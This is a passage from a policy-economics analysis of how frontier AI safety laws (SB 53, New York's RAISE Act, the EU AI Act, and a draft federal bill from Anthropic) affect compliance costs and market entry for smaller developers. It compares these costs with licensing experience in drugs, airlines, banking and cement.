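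A newcomer of this kind might not have to comply at all. The rental formula puts MiniMax's final runs, which cost about $32 million in total, at around 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the American thresholds. Better training methods also help newcomers stay exempt. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that such methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model after two years with an eighth of the compute and stay below a 10^26 threshold. Cheaper chips don't have this effect, because they reduce the price of a 10^26 FLOP run but not the number of operations.

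### Costs missing from the estimates

All these estimates came before SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the Illinois audit law, and the EU's Code of Practice, which tells developers how they can comply with the final version of the EU's AI Act. The estimates therefore leave out some of the costs that these rules create.

The $56.40 wage covers office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, but engineers would often have to answer questions about a model's security or test results. An engineer's time is worth more than the salary if the engineer would otherwise have been improving a product. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic earns about $14 million in revenue per employee. At that rate, 1,140 hours, or a little over half a working year, would be worth $7.7 million. This surely overstates the loss, because a company doesn't lose its average revenue per employee when someone spends time on compliance.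 Even so, $7.7 million is small compared with the $17 billion that Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

The cost of legal risk is harder to estimate. If a developer thought it had a 5% chance each year of paying SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, the expected cost would be $50,000 a year, but it would probably spend more than that to avoid the fine. Two extra lawyers at €200,000 each would cost about $430,000 a year. Adding that to the high estimate for the Commerce Department's rule would nearly double it.

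Several governments may also ask for similar documents. Suppose a developer spends 1,140 hours on its first set of filings and 30% as long adapting them for each of three other jurisdictions. That comes to 2,166 hours, or about $856,000 at $395 an hour. New York also requires large developers to fund its regulator. If the office cost $10 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million, more than four times the high estimate for filing reports. The actual charge will depend on the size of the office and the number of companies.

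An outside audit would cost more than most filings. Five auditors working for 60 days at $3,000 a day each, the rate that The Future Society used for outside experts, would charge $900,000, or 0.9% of the cost of a $100 million training run. The developer's staff would also have to find records and answer questions. An annual audit could easily become the largest expense of complying with a law that otherwise requires only reporting.

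Disclosure of secrets could cost more than everything else on this list. In 2024 OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion on research computing other than final runs. If a report revealed just 1% of what the company learned from that work, competitors would get findings that cost about $45 million to produce. Neither the Commerce proposal nor SB 53 would normally expose such secrets, because the department promised to keep answers confidential and California lets developers redact trade secrets. But unlike the other costs, any secrets a leading developer did disclose would help the competitors trailing it.

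The estimates can also be too high, because a company that already tests its models and publishes the results would pay for some of those ten staff anyway.

### Why a small share of spending can strain a new company

A company's total spending is a poor guide to how much it could spend on something else. A start-up that has raised $200 million to train its first frontier model might sign a $150 million computing contract that it can't cancel and set aside $40 million for staff. That would leave $10 million for problems such as a failed run or a customer that pays late.

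Suppose the law requires the evaluations and documents in the European draft, at a cost of $1.53 million. This is 0.8% of the $190 million the start-up has already committed, but 15% of its free cash. A permanent team of ten would cost $3.4 million a year, which is 1.8% of the committed money and 34% of the free cash. The start-up must also pay before it has earned anything from the model. If a training run fails, the start-up may have to go back to its investors sooner than planned and on worse terms.

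Free cash matters less to a company that can easily raise more. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, as Nolan reports, but that hardly affects its ability to pay for compliance, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public on a huge scale. Even the start-up might manage. Investors who will put in $200 million would probably put in $201.5 million if they knew about the rule from the beginning, and the rule would rarely be the reason they refused. The cost is most dangerous when the company doesn't expect it and has already committed its money, and investors are nervous.

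A start-up's compliance costs depend heavily on how the law is written. Under SB 53, a start-up with little revenue would not need a published framework or outside evaluators. If its short transparency reports and a procedure for reporting incidents took 100 hours a year, they would cost $39,500, or 0.4% of its free cash, even at $395 an hour. Under a law with the same compute threshold but no revenue threshold, the start-up could need the full team of ten before it had sold any subscriptions.

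## Whether the costs fall hardest on smaller developers

A cheap rule can still weigh more on small companies than on large ones, as the restaurant example showed, and a simple formula shows by how much. If a developer spends x dollars a year on AI, its yearly compliance cost is

C(x) = F + v·x

where F is the fixed cost and v is the scaling cost, as a fraction of spending. Dividing by x gives the cost share:

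C(x)/x = F/x + v

As a developer grows, the fixed cost takes a smaller share (F/x), while the variable cost takes the same share (v). Economists call a cost regressive if it takes a larger share from small firms than from large ones, so any rule with a fixed cost is at least slightly regressive.

### Reporting and licensing in an invented example

Suppose a reporting duty costs every developer $1 million a year. That is 1% of the budget of a developer that spends $100 million a year, and 0.05% of the budget of one that spends $2 billion. If a licensing regime instead cost every developer 2% of its budget, the smaller developer would pay $2 million and the larger one $40 million.

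The two regimes cost a developer the same when its spending, x, equals F/v, which is $1 million / 0.02 = $50 million. Below that level, licensing is cheaper because its cost is proportional to spending. A developer that spends $20 million would pay $400,000 for its licence but $1 million for its reports.

The reporting duty puts the developer that spends $100 million at a disadvantage to its larger rival, but it costs that developer half as much as the licence would. The developer would probably prefer the reporting duty. In Schmalensee's model, entry depends on the newcomer's own costs, so a regressive rule may keep out fewer newcomers than a proportional one if it costs them less.

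The proportional regime can also burden companies unevenly, because a company's profit may not rise in line with its spending. In the earlier example of two subscription companies, the established company spent $1.4 billion a year and made a profit of $875 million, while its rival spent $1.25 billion and made $50 million. If neither changed its prices, a charge of 2% of spending would take $28 million from the established company, or 3% of its profit, and $25 million from the rival, or half of its profit.

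A real licence would have a fixed cost too, since every applicant must learn the procedure and prepare an application. If that adds $3 million a year, the licence costs more than the reporting duty for developers of every size. Small developers would still save money under the licence if its fixed cost were well below $1 million. With a fixed cost of $400,000, for example, the licence would be cheaper than reporting for any developer spending less than $30 million.

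Legislators could also exempt developers that spend less than $500 million from the reporting duty. The table shows the cost share under each version.

| Regime | Spends $20 million | Spends $100 million | Spends $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting: $1 million | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Licence: 2% of spending | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Licence: $3 million plus 2% | 17% | 5% | 2.15% |
| Reporting: $1 million, exempt below $500 million | 0% | 0% | 0.05% |

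With the exemption, reporting is the cheapest regime for developers of every size. But legislators could just as easily exempt small developers from licensing, and licensing with an exemption would cost them less than a reporting duty without one. Whether small developers are exempt therefore matters more to them than whether the rule is a licence or a reporting duty.

### How regressive the European estimate is

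The Future Society's estimate for a strict draft of the EU's AI law follows the same pattern. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP requires about 33 times the investment of one trained with 10^24, but its compliance cost is only about 1.7 times as high. A straight line through those two points gives a fixed cost of about €805,000 and a scaling cost of about 0.03% of the investment. The fit is rough, because The Future Society's cost estimates for two models in between are about a tenth above the line. Still, it suggests that fixed costs make up nearly all of the smaller model's compliance cost and more than half of the larger one's.

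The burden is small but regressive. If the smaller model's developer paid the same 0.07% share as the larger model's, its bill would be about €43,000 instead of €824,000. The difference, roughly €780,000, is less than two safety researchers would earn in a year under the estimate. An extra cost of that size would rarely stop a company that was ready to invest €60 million, but it could stop one that hoped to rent chips and train a model for €2 million.

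Some of this regressivity comes from assuming that paperwork costs €360,000 for every model, which is 44% of the smaller model's bill and 25% of the larger one's. A law that accepted simpler paperwork from small developers would be less regressive.

### Compute, spending and revenue tests

Compute is useful for judging which models might be dangerous, but it is a poor measure of what a developer can afford. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could be a minor project at a giant company or the only product of a start-up.

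Spending is a better measure of a company's resources, and it covers a well-funded laboratory that has no customers yet. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. New York's RAISE Act, before its later amendments, also used training cost, with thresholds of about $100 million and, for some smaller models, $5 million.

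A revenue test limits the duties to companies with income to pay for compliance, so it exempts a new laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. It could also cover a company for the wrong reason, such as a large retailer that earns nothing from AI. A law can avoid this by counting only revenue from AI.

Developers can manipulate some of these measures. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger DeepSeek model that had helped to train V3. A developer can also lower one measure by raising another, because machine-generated training data is cheap but takes a lot of computing, while data written by people is expensive but takes none.

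Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger the duties. This makes the rule harder to evade, but it also covers more small companies than a rule that requires a developer to pass both. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers above both its compute and revenue thresholds, so a company could avoid them by staying below either one.

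They also want developers to submit itemised accounts of their compute and costs, leaving out work done only to reduce risks to society. Otherwise a company just below the threshold might skip a safety test to avoid crossing it. The accounts would be another fixed cost, and companies near the threshold would have to take the most care over them, because a company that has used ten times the threshold does not need a precise count to know that the law covers it.

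### The jump in duties at the threshold

A company that crosses a threshold takes on the whole fixed cost at once. Suppose SB 53's heavier duties require the ten-person team from the earlier estimate, at $3.4 million a year. A company whose revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would have to start spending 0.7% of it on the team. Some of that work recurs, and Reason Foundation complains that large developers must file quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments even when nothing has changed.

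If the company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, it needs $17 million in extra revenue to pay for the team. A company that expected to take in $505 million might therefore delay a few sales until January, but one that expected $600 million would have no reason to. The incentive to stay small affects few companies, and few investors would want a young company to stop growing to save $3.4 million. SB 53 also uses the previous year's revenue, which gives a growing company some time to prepare.

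Staying below a compute threshold is easier. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could make it 5% smaller and probably lose very little performance. It might also be able to change how it counts compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving out repeated calculations and abandoned branches of training, which Casper and colleagues regard as a loophole. This avoidance does little harm to competition, since the company still releases a model, but the public learns less about a model that is almost as powerful as the ones the law covers.

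Legislators can avoid a sudden jump in a fee at the threshold by charging only for spending above it, much as an income tax does. If the fee were 2% of spending above $500 million, a company that spent $501 million would pay $20,000. Required documents, such as safety frameworks, can't be scaled this way, but a law can introduce duties in steps, as SB 53 does.

### Why a fixed compute threshold catches more companies

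Ball's warning about fixed thresholds also applies to a company whose budget never grows. At the rental price used earlier, $225 million for 10^26 FLOP, a $30 million final training run uses about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the price halves every two years, $30 million will buy 10^26 FLOP in about six years.

The number of models above each threshold has grown quickly. In December 2023, The Future Society counted two private-sector models above 10^25 FLOP and none above 10^26. By late 2026 the leading models used roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Far fewer companies would have trained them, because one developer can train many models.

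Kumar and Manning also looked at a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that this rule would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A moving threshold spares companies that have fallen behind, but they may find it hard to plan, since whether the law covers a model would depend on what their competitors had trained. As the threshold rises, the law could also stop covering models that are still dangerous.

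Better training methods create the opposite problem by letting developers build equally capable models below the threshold. Reason Foundation thinks efficiency doubles only every 16 months, half as fast as the earlier estimate. Even so, it warns that a fixed threshold would eventually miss powerful new models while still covering older, less efficient ones.

So legislators would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same capabilities, but raise it to keep sparing companies with the same budget. A single compute threshold can't do both. But a law can add a revenue or spending test, as SB 53 does, to spare companies that would struggle with the cost.

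Someone still has to update the thresholds. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53 every year (Tran, 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*), but only the legislature can adopt them. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a way to replace compute as the measure, not just change the number, if it stops being useful. Casper and colleagues suggest reviews every three or six months. Reviews that frequent would keep the thresholds current, but a company near one of them might have to pay a lawyer each time to find out whether the law now covered it.

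### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

These problems were first argued over publicly in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft was based on a policy framework that Anthropic (2026) had published in June. The framework would impose duties only on developers that trained models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

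The duties would go well beyond SB 53. A covered developer would publish a risk report every six months, certify every year that it had followed its safety framework, hire an independent evaluator, and test its own defences against intruders. A rough estimate of the cost is $4.3 million a year, which combines the earlier estimates for the ten-person team and the $900,000 audit. The total excludes the security work, which could be expensive.

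The draft bill described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) would have independent evaluators check developers' models and tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk. The department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

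David Sacks attacked this draft in October, warning that its compute threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. EconoTimes reported that the proposed threshold is about 100 times below the compute that leading models use, and that Sacks argued companies with more money could absorb the costs more easily.

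If the threshold stood alone, he would have a strong case. At the same rental price, a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $22.5 million, so duties costing $4.3 million would add 19%. They would add 0.2% to a 10^27 FLOP run, which costs about $2.25 billion. As computing got cheaper, more start-ups would reach the threshold. Even then, "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most software companies build on other people's models and never train one this large.

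If the bill also includes the framework's money test, the objection is much weaker, because a start-up whose only large expense is one $22.5 million run would be exempt. The smallest covered developer would either earn $500 million a year from AI or spend $1 billion on research, and the duties would cost it 0.9% of that revenue or 0.4% of that spending. The bill may include the test, since Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

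Anthropic argues for a low compute threshold because dangerous models may not need 10^26 FLOP to train. It expects the compute needed to train such a model to fall over time and suggests that a test of capabilities may eventually be necessary. It also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks, so a developer that sells such a model in Europe will already have done some of the work needed to comply with a reporting duty.

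Anthropic has also become more lenient towards medium-sized companies. Its earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested covering developers with about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The 2026 framework kept the $1 billion figure for research but raised the revenue figure to $500 million and counted only revenue from AI.

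Safety advocates criticized the draft for asking too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves without meeting any official standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. That would reduce smaller developers' costs, but the audits might be worth little. Licensing the evaluators, an idea Anthropic raised in its framework, could improve the audits but would probably make them more expensive, since fewer firms could offer them. Because an audit fee is largely a fixed cost, the increase would be hardest on the smallest companies the law covered.

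If federal rules overrode state laws, developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP would save some fixed costs, because they could follow one set of rules instead of several. Developers that use between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would gain nothing, because the state laws on frontier models do not cover them.

Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws. Cimino's statement addressed what he saw as the four main criticisms, which did not include the burden on start-ups.

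### Which newcomers the rules would reach

"Small developer" can mean very different companies. The table applies four rules to three invented ones:

- a start-up that adapts an open model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, and spends $20 million a year
- a new laboratory with no revenue that spends $1.2 billion a year on research and has trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP
- an open-weight developer, which publishes the weights of its own models, with $80 million in revenue, $200 million in research spending and a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP

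| Rule | Start-up | New laboratory | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No duties | Basic duties | No duties |
| 10^25 FLOP alone | No duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| 10^25 FLOP and Anthropic's money test | No duties | Full duties | No duties |
| Michigan's bill | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

None of these rules applies to the start-up. It could still suffer indirectly if the developer of the free model it uses stopped publishing new ones because of a rule. For a start-up that wants to train its own large model, the price of computing is a much bigger obstacle than these rules. SB 53 also set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups, universities and non-profits, with a plan due by January 2027. If California builds it, the benefit of cheaper computing could outweigh compliance costs for such companies.

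Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. If such a company trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, SB 53's basic duties, such as incident reporting, apply even before it has any revenue. Anthropic's framework would impose full duties once the company's research spending passed $1 billion a year. For the laboratory in the table, the paperwork would cost $4.3 million, less than 0.4% of its research budget, so this cost is very unlikely to keep the laboratory out of the market.

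Some people who speak for newcomers seem to find SB 53 tolerable. Tran reports that Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Ben Brooks, who had earlier spoken for Stability AI, opposed SB 1047 but praised SB 53 as more balanced. However, SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and they might not say the same of a law that started at 10^25.

Open-weight developers have the most to lose from a low threshold. Z.ai and MiniMax, which both publish model weights, are probably close to 10^25 FLOP. MiniMax's final runs used an estimated total of around 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the same calculation gives about 1.2 × 10^25 for Z.ai. Each total covers several models, so any single run may have been below the threshold, but probably not by much. Duties costing $4.3 million would have equalled 2% of Z.ai's spending on research computing and 3% of MiniMax's.

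Some duties also fit open-weight developers badly. Anthropic's framework would require a developer to protect its weights from theft, which is useful before release but pointless once anyone can download them. It also suggests that in extreme cases an agency could require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, which is possible only if the developer hasn't published the weights.

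An open-weight developer can also be a well-funded newcomer. Reflection AI, an American start-up, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open frontier models. If it spent more than $1 billion a year on research, Anthropic's money test would not exempt it, but the company could afford the paperwork as easily as Safe Superintelligence could.

The companies most at risk are therefore those that can train a 10^25 FLOP model but have only a few hundred million dollars a year to spend. Customers would pay more if these companies disappeared, because a cheap model well behind the frontier still limits what the leading developers can charge if it is good enough for most work.

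## What waiting for permission costs

The costs counted so far are for staff, auditors and documents, and a developer can pay most of them while it keeps selling its models. A developer that needs a licence also has to stop and wait for a decision. Officials may refuse the licence, and they may not have decided in advance what an applicant must do to get one.

### The price of a three-month wait

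A hypothetical model costs $1 billion to develop. If capital costs 10% a year, a three-month wait for approval costs the developer $25 million. Without the wait, the model would earn $2 billion in gross profit, spread evenly over the 12 months before rivals' newer models made it obsolete. If the rivals' release dates don't move, the wait leaves only nine months of sales, and the developer loses a further $500 million.

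Even the $25 million is more than 50 times the high estimate of $450,300 a year for the Commerce Department's reporting rule. The $500 million is more than 1,000 times that estimate, and more than 100 times the $4.3 million a year that the duties in Anthropic's framework might cost.

The larger loss occurs only if rivals have a shorter wait. If every developer waits three months, the newer models also arrive three months late, so the model still gets its 12 months on sale. The delay then costs its developer tens of millions of dollars instead of hundreds. Customers also lose, because they get every new model later. But if a developer waits six months while its rivals wait three, its model again gets only nine months of sales. The difference between companies' waits therefore affects competition more than the average wait does.

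European makers of medical devices have a similar problem with patents, which run from the date of filing, so a long safety assessment uses up part of the protection. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* cites an economic model in which companies would put about 13% more effort into developing the highest-risk devices for Europe if those devices had three extra years of protection. Legislatures can't easily make up for delays to AI models in this way, because a model's lead lasts only until a rival releases a better one.

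### Refusal and unclear requirements

If the agency refused the finished model outright, the developer would lose the whole $2 billion. A 5% risk of refusal therefore has an expected cost of $100 million. A refusal before training would cost much less, because the developer would not yet have paid for the training run.

A refusal often means more waiting. The General Accounting Office estimated in 1995 that the FDA turned down 40% to 50% of new drug applications. But as Carpenter (2004) explains in *Protection without Capture*, the FDA never formally rejects a drug. It calls the drug "not approvable", and the company may come back with more data. A rich company can keep trying longer than a poor one, which may run out of money and give up.

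Unclear requirements make the wait longer, because a developer that has to guess which tests the agency wants may run the wrong ones. If the requirements are clear, the developer can run the right tests during training and submit the results on the first day.

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, measured approval times for high-risk medical devices in the United States. The first company to apply with a new kind of device spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in review than the companies that followed. The novelty of the technology explained little of this. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* attributes the delay to regulatory uncertainty, including uncertainty about what an application should contain. The delay took up 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself. Companies short of money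 were 25% to 52% less common among pioneers than among followers, which suggests that many small firms preferred to let someone else go first.

### Who suffers more from the same wait

Suppose a leading developer and a newcomer each finish a model like the one above, and both wait three months for approval. The leader still sells an older, approved model that earns $100 million a month, so it takes in $300 million during the wait, while the newcomer takes in nothing.

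A developer also has to keep paying its staff while it waits for permission. The start-up in the earlier example had $40 million for staff and $10 million of free cash. If the $40 million was meant to last a year, three more months of salaries would use up all the free cash. The start-up could ask its investors for more money, but it couldn't tell them when it would have something to sell. Carpenter argues that in the drug industry, too, a delay that an established firm can absorb may cripple a start-up.

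If only the most powerful models need approval, the leader can suffer more than its rivals. It may earn its biggest profits in the months before anyone matches its model, and a review would delay release during those months. The columnist Erick Erickson, in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If only the closed models had to wait three months, most of that lead would disappear. The leader may also have to apply first, while the agency is still working out what to require, as the pioneers did with medical devices. Its followers can then copy what worked.

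### Airline certificates

From 1938 an American airline needed a certificate of "public convenience and necessity" from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly major interstate routes. Stigler observed that the Board had never admitted a new trunk airline. That was still true later in the 1970s, even though 79 airlines had applied for a trunk certificate since 1950, according to *Airline Deregulation*, a Heritage Foundation report from the last years of the system.

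Airlines that flew only within California did not need the Civil Aeronautics Board's consent. The economists Michael Levine and William Jordan studied them in the 1960s and found that their fares were about half those of the airlines the Board regulated. California's busy routes may explain some of the difference, but it is too large to dismiss.

The U.S. *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* was meant to leave prices and services to "competitive market forces". New airlines soon began flying between states, although they still had to satisfy the FAA that they were safe. So the main barrier had been the Civil Aeronautics Board's power to decide whether the country needed another airline, not the safety checks.

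Erickson uses the Board as a warning against an approval process for AI based on model size. The warning would apply to an agency that could consider how a new model might affect existing developers, or refuse a model without giving reasons. It applies less to an agency that approves every model that meets its requirements, as in *Certified Safe*. Even there, officials keep a lot of discretion until someone settles the tests.

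### How a neutral regulator can favour familiar companies

Carpenter argues that an approval system can protect established companies even if they have no influence over it. In Carpenter's model, the regulator cares about its reputation for keeping the public safe. Approving a dangerous drug would permanently damage that reputation, so the regulator keeps studying test results until it is confident enough to stop. Patients who want the drug press the regulator to hurry.

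The regulator's uncertainty about how dangerous a product is falls during the review, according to this formula:

S = 1 / (1/s + t/n)

Here s is the starting uncertainty, t is the months of review so far, and n measures how noisy the test results are. Suppose n is 12 and the regulator approves a product that looks safe once S falls to 1. (In the full model, the decision also depends on how dangerous the product looks and how badly people want it.) If the regulator has dealt with the company many times, s might be 2, and the review takes six months. If it has never heard of the company, s might be 4, and the review takes nine months.

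The unknown company waits three months longer, even though the two products may be equally safe and nobody has lobbied anyone. In the example of the $1 billion model, that delay costs it $500 million. Carpenter shows that a regulator sometimes approves a familiar company's product faster than an unknown company's, even if the familiar company has a worse safety record than average, because the regulator knows what to expect from it.

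The first company to treat a disease has a separate advantage. Patients with no treatment press the regulator hardest to approve a drug, and many of them stop once they have one that works. The next company's drug then gets a slower review, sometimes even if it is better.

Carpenter's theory fits several earlier findings. The economist Mary Olson found that, among drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, reviews were shorter for companies that had more employees, did more research and submitted more applications. Carpenter's model predicts much the same pattern without the capture that Stigler would have inferred from it. The advantage may not be permanent, since Olson reported in 1999 that it had disappeared.

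*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues, 2010) tested the theory on 1,080 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006. Later drugs for the same disease took longer to approve. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's place in the queue added 3.6 months. Differences between diseases strongly influenced this pattern, but differences between companies did not, which is evidence against capture. The data include only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, so they can't show whether it rejected later drugs more often.

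The advantage of familiarity would probably carry over to AI. An agency that reviewed one or two models a year from each of a few developers would soon know those developers well. The advantage of being first should be weaker, because Carpenter finds that it shrinks when new products arrive often, and people who already have a good AI model still want a better one.

### Drug fees and small companies

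In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees, and the agency agreed to review most applications by set deadlines. The fee for a full application was about $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025, but a company with fewer than 500 employees can usually have it waived for its first application. The waiver removes a fixed cost that would be hard on a small firm, but it doesn't pay for clinical trials or shorten the review. Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues found that the 1992 law had no effect on the extra months that latecomers waited.

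The approval standard may matter more than the fee. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that a drug worked as well as that it was safe. In a 1990 study that Carpenter summarises, the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the new requirement reduced innovation more at small companies than at large ones.

Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied the opposite change, comparing established types of medical device for which the FDA had relaxed its rules with others for which it had not. Where the rules were relaxed, more companies entered, they developed more new technologies and better ones, and the prices of procedures that used the devices fell. Innovation increased most among small firms and those with little experience of regulation. However, these kinds of device were already familiar, and officials would have less information if they relaxed the rules for a new kind of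 AI model.

### New banks after 2008

The United States gained more than 130 new banks a year on average from 1976 to 2009, but four in total from 2010 to 2015. A new bank needs a charter and deposit insurance. In 2009 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) tightened the terms of that insurance by requiring new banks to keep to their approved business plans for seven years instead of three.

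The application fee was too small to explain the shortage of new banks. Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, put the typical state's fee at $3,000, compared with a capital requirement of $1.5 million. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Improve the Bank Charter Application Process* (2025) attributes the shortage to a complex procedure involving several agencies, and adds that the agencies have been reluctant to charter financial technology companies.

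Adams and Gramlich, who worked at the Federal Reserve, tried to separate the effect of regulation from that of the weak economy. They used records of where and when new banks opened to estimate the effects of interest rates, local incomes, population and changes in the law. Their main model predicts 136 new banks in 2006. If only the economy and interest rates change to those of 2013, it predicts 34, a fall of 75%. If the economy stays as it was in 2006 but everything else changes as it did after the crisis, it predicts nine, a fall of 94%.

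The two falls add up to more than 100% because either cause could have put off the same founder. The second fall reflects everything that changed around the same time as the new rules, including how risky banking seemed. Adams and Gramlich therefore conclude that regulation alone could account for anywhere from none of the decline to more than 90% of it. Existing banks also stopped expanding into new areas, although the FDIC's seven-year rule did not apply to them.

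Only nine new banks opened in 2023, although the economy had recovered and interest rates had risen above 5%, so the weak economy was probably not the main cause of the decline. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) examined the years from 1960 to 2023 and found that technology had the largest effect, perhaps because online banking lets a large bank serve a town without opening a branch there. It estimates that lighter regulation and lower capital requirements together would add only a few new banks a year (the article gives two figures, "five to six" and 13), compared with an average of 185 new banks a year before the crisis. The paper's measure of regulation is crude, since it counts pages of federal rules for every industry, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a licence caused every fall in entry that follows it.

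### Permits for cement plants

The clearest evidence that a permit can enrich established companies comes from the cement industry. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require operating permits for large polluters and an additional environmental certification for brand-new plants. Industry sources thought the certification would add $5 million to $10 million to the cost of building a plant.

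Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied American cement plants from 1980 to 1999. There were 15 entries before the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments and four after. Ryan modeled companies' decisions to enter the market, expand or leave, and estimated the entry costs that would explain those decisions. The average cost of entry rose by 22% after the amendments, from $183 million to $223 million.

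Ryan then simulated a regional market with two established companies and two possible entrants. At the higher entry cost, the market had four competitors for 40% less time, and the price of cement rose by about 2%. The largest established company's profits rose by about 6%, or $33 million. Nationwide, customers and producers together lost at least $810 million. These figures leave out the benefits of cleaner air, which was the law's purpose.

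The estimated cost of entry rose by about $41 million, several times what the industry expected certification to cost. Delay and uncertainty could explain some of the gap, but so could anything else that changed around 1990. Far fewer companies also left the industry, six after the change compared with 51 before it. The $33 million gain is uncertain too, with a standard error of $19 million.

Still, the law exempted existing plants from the certification that new ones needed, which is the feature that most worries critics of licensing. A licence that exempted AI models already on the market would have the same feature.

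### Approval as a recommendation to buyers

A licence can also help a newcomer find customers. A hospital that can't judge the safety of an AI model may buy from a famous developer because that seems safer. If officials have tested the newcomer's model too, the hospital has less reason to insist on a famous developer. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, use a mathematical model to show how approval can give consumers confidence in products they know little about.

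A new bank, for example, puts up with a slow application partly because it gets FDIC deposit insurance at the end. Without that insurance, few people would trust their savings to a bank they had never heard of.

The benefit of approval could exceed the revenue lost to the delay. Suppose that, without a licence, buyers' distrust would hold the newcomer in the earlier example to $100 million a month, or $1.2 billion over 12 months. If approval removed the distrust, the newcomer would earn the full $167 million a month. Over the nine months left after the wait, that comes to $1.5 billion, which is $300 million more.

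This works only if the agency tests what buyers care about. A hospital wants to know whether a model gives the right dose of a drug, which it can't learn from a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Voluntary certification of the kind Ball proposes could also reassure buyers, without stopping anyone from selling an uncertified model.

### Deadlines, deemed approval and early advice

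The simplest way to limit delay is a deadline. A deadline is stronger with "deemed approval", under which an application counts as approved if the agency hasn't answered in time. With a 30-day limit, the developer of the $1 billion model would lose at most about $167 million in sales. Deemed approval also stops officials from keeping a company out by never replying. But they could still refuse an application they had no time to read, or send it back as incomplete and restart the 30 days.

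A deadline could close the gap in waiting times between familiar and unfamiliar companies, at some risk to the public. In the example based on Carpenter's model, a six-month limit would give both companies an answer on the same day. By then the regulator's uncertainty would have fallen to 1 for the familiar company's product but would still be 1.33 for the newcomer's.

The FDA's experience suggests that this risk is real. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) found that the agency approved many drugs just before their deadlines, and that these drugs later had more safety problems than others. More staff would help, but hiring them requires funding. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that company fees fund 65% of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates the terms with the industry every five years, which the institute thinks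 gives companies leverage over it.

Early advice can save time without cutting the review short. Since 2012 the FDA has offered a "breakthrough" designation for drugs that treat serious conditions and, in early tests, look much better than existing treatments. Senior officials guide the company throughout development. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) describes a study which found that the programme brought drugs to market sooner while maintaining safety standards. An AI agency could offer similar help to first-time applicants, who have the most to learn about its requirements. It would have to limit how many it helped, because the officials giving advice would probably also be reviewing other applications, which would then take longer.

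## What reporting rules did to competition in other industries

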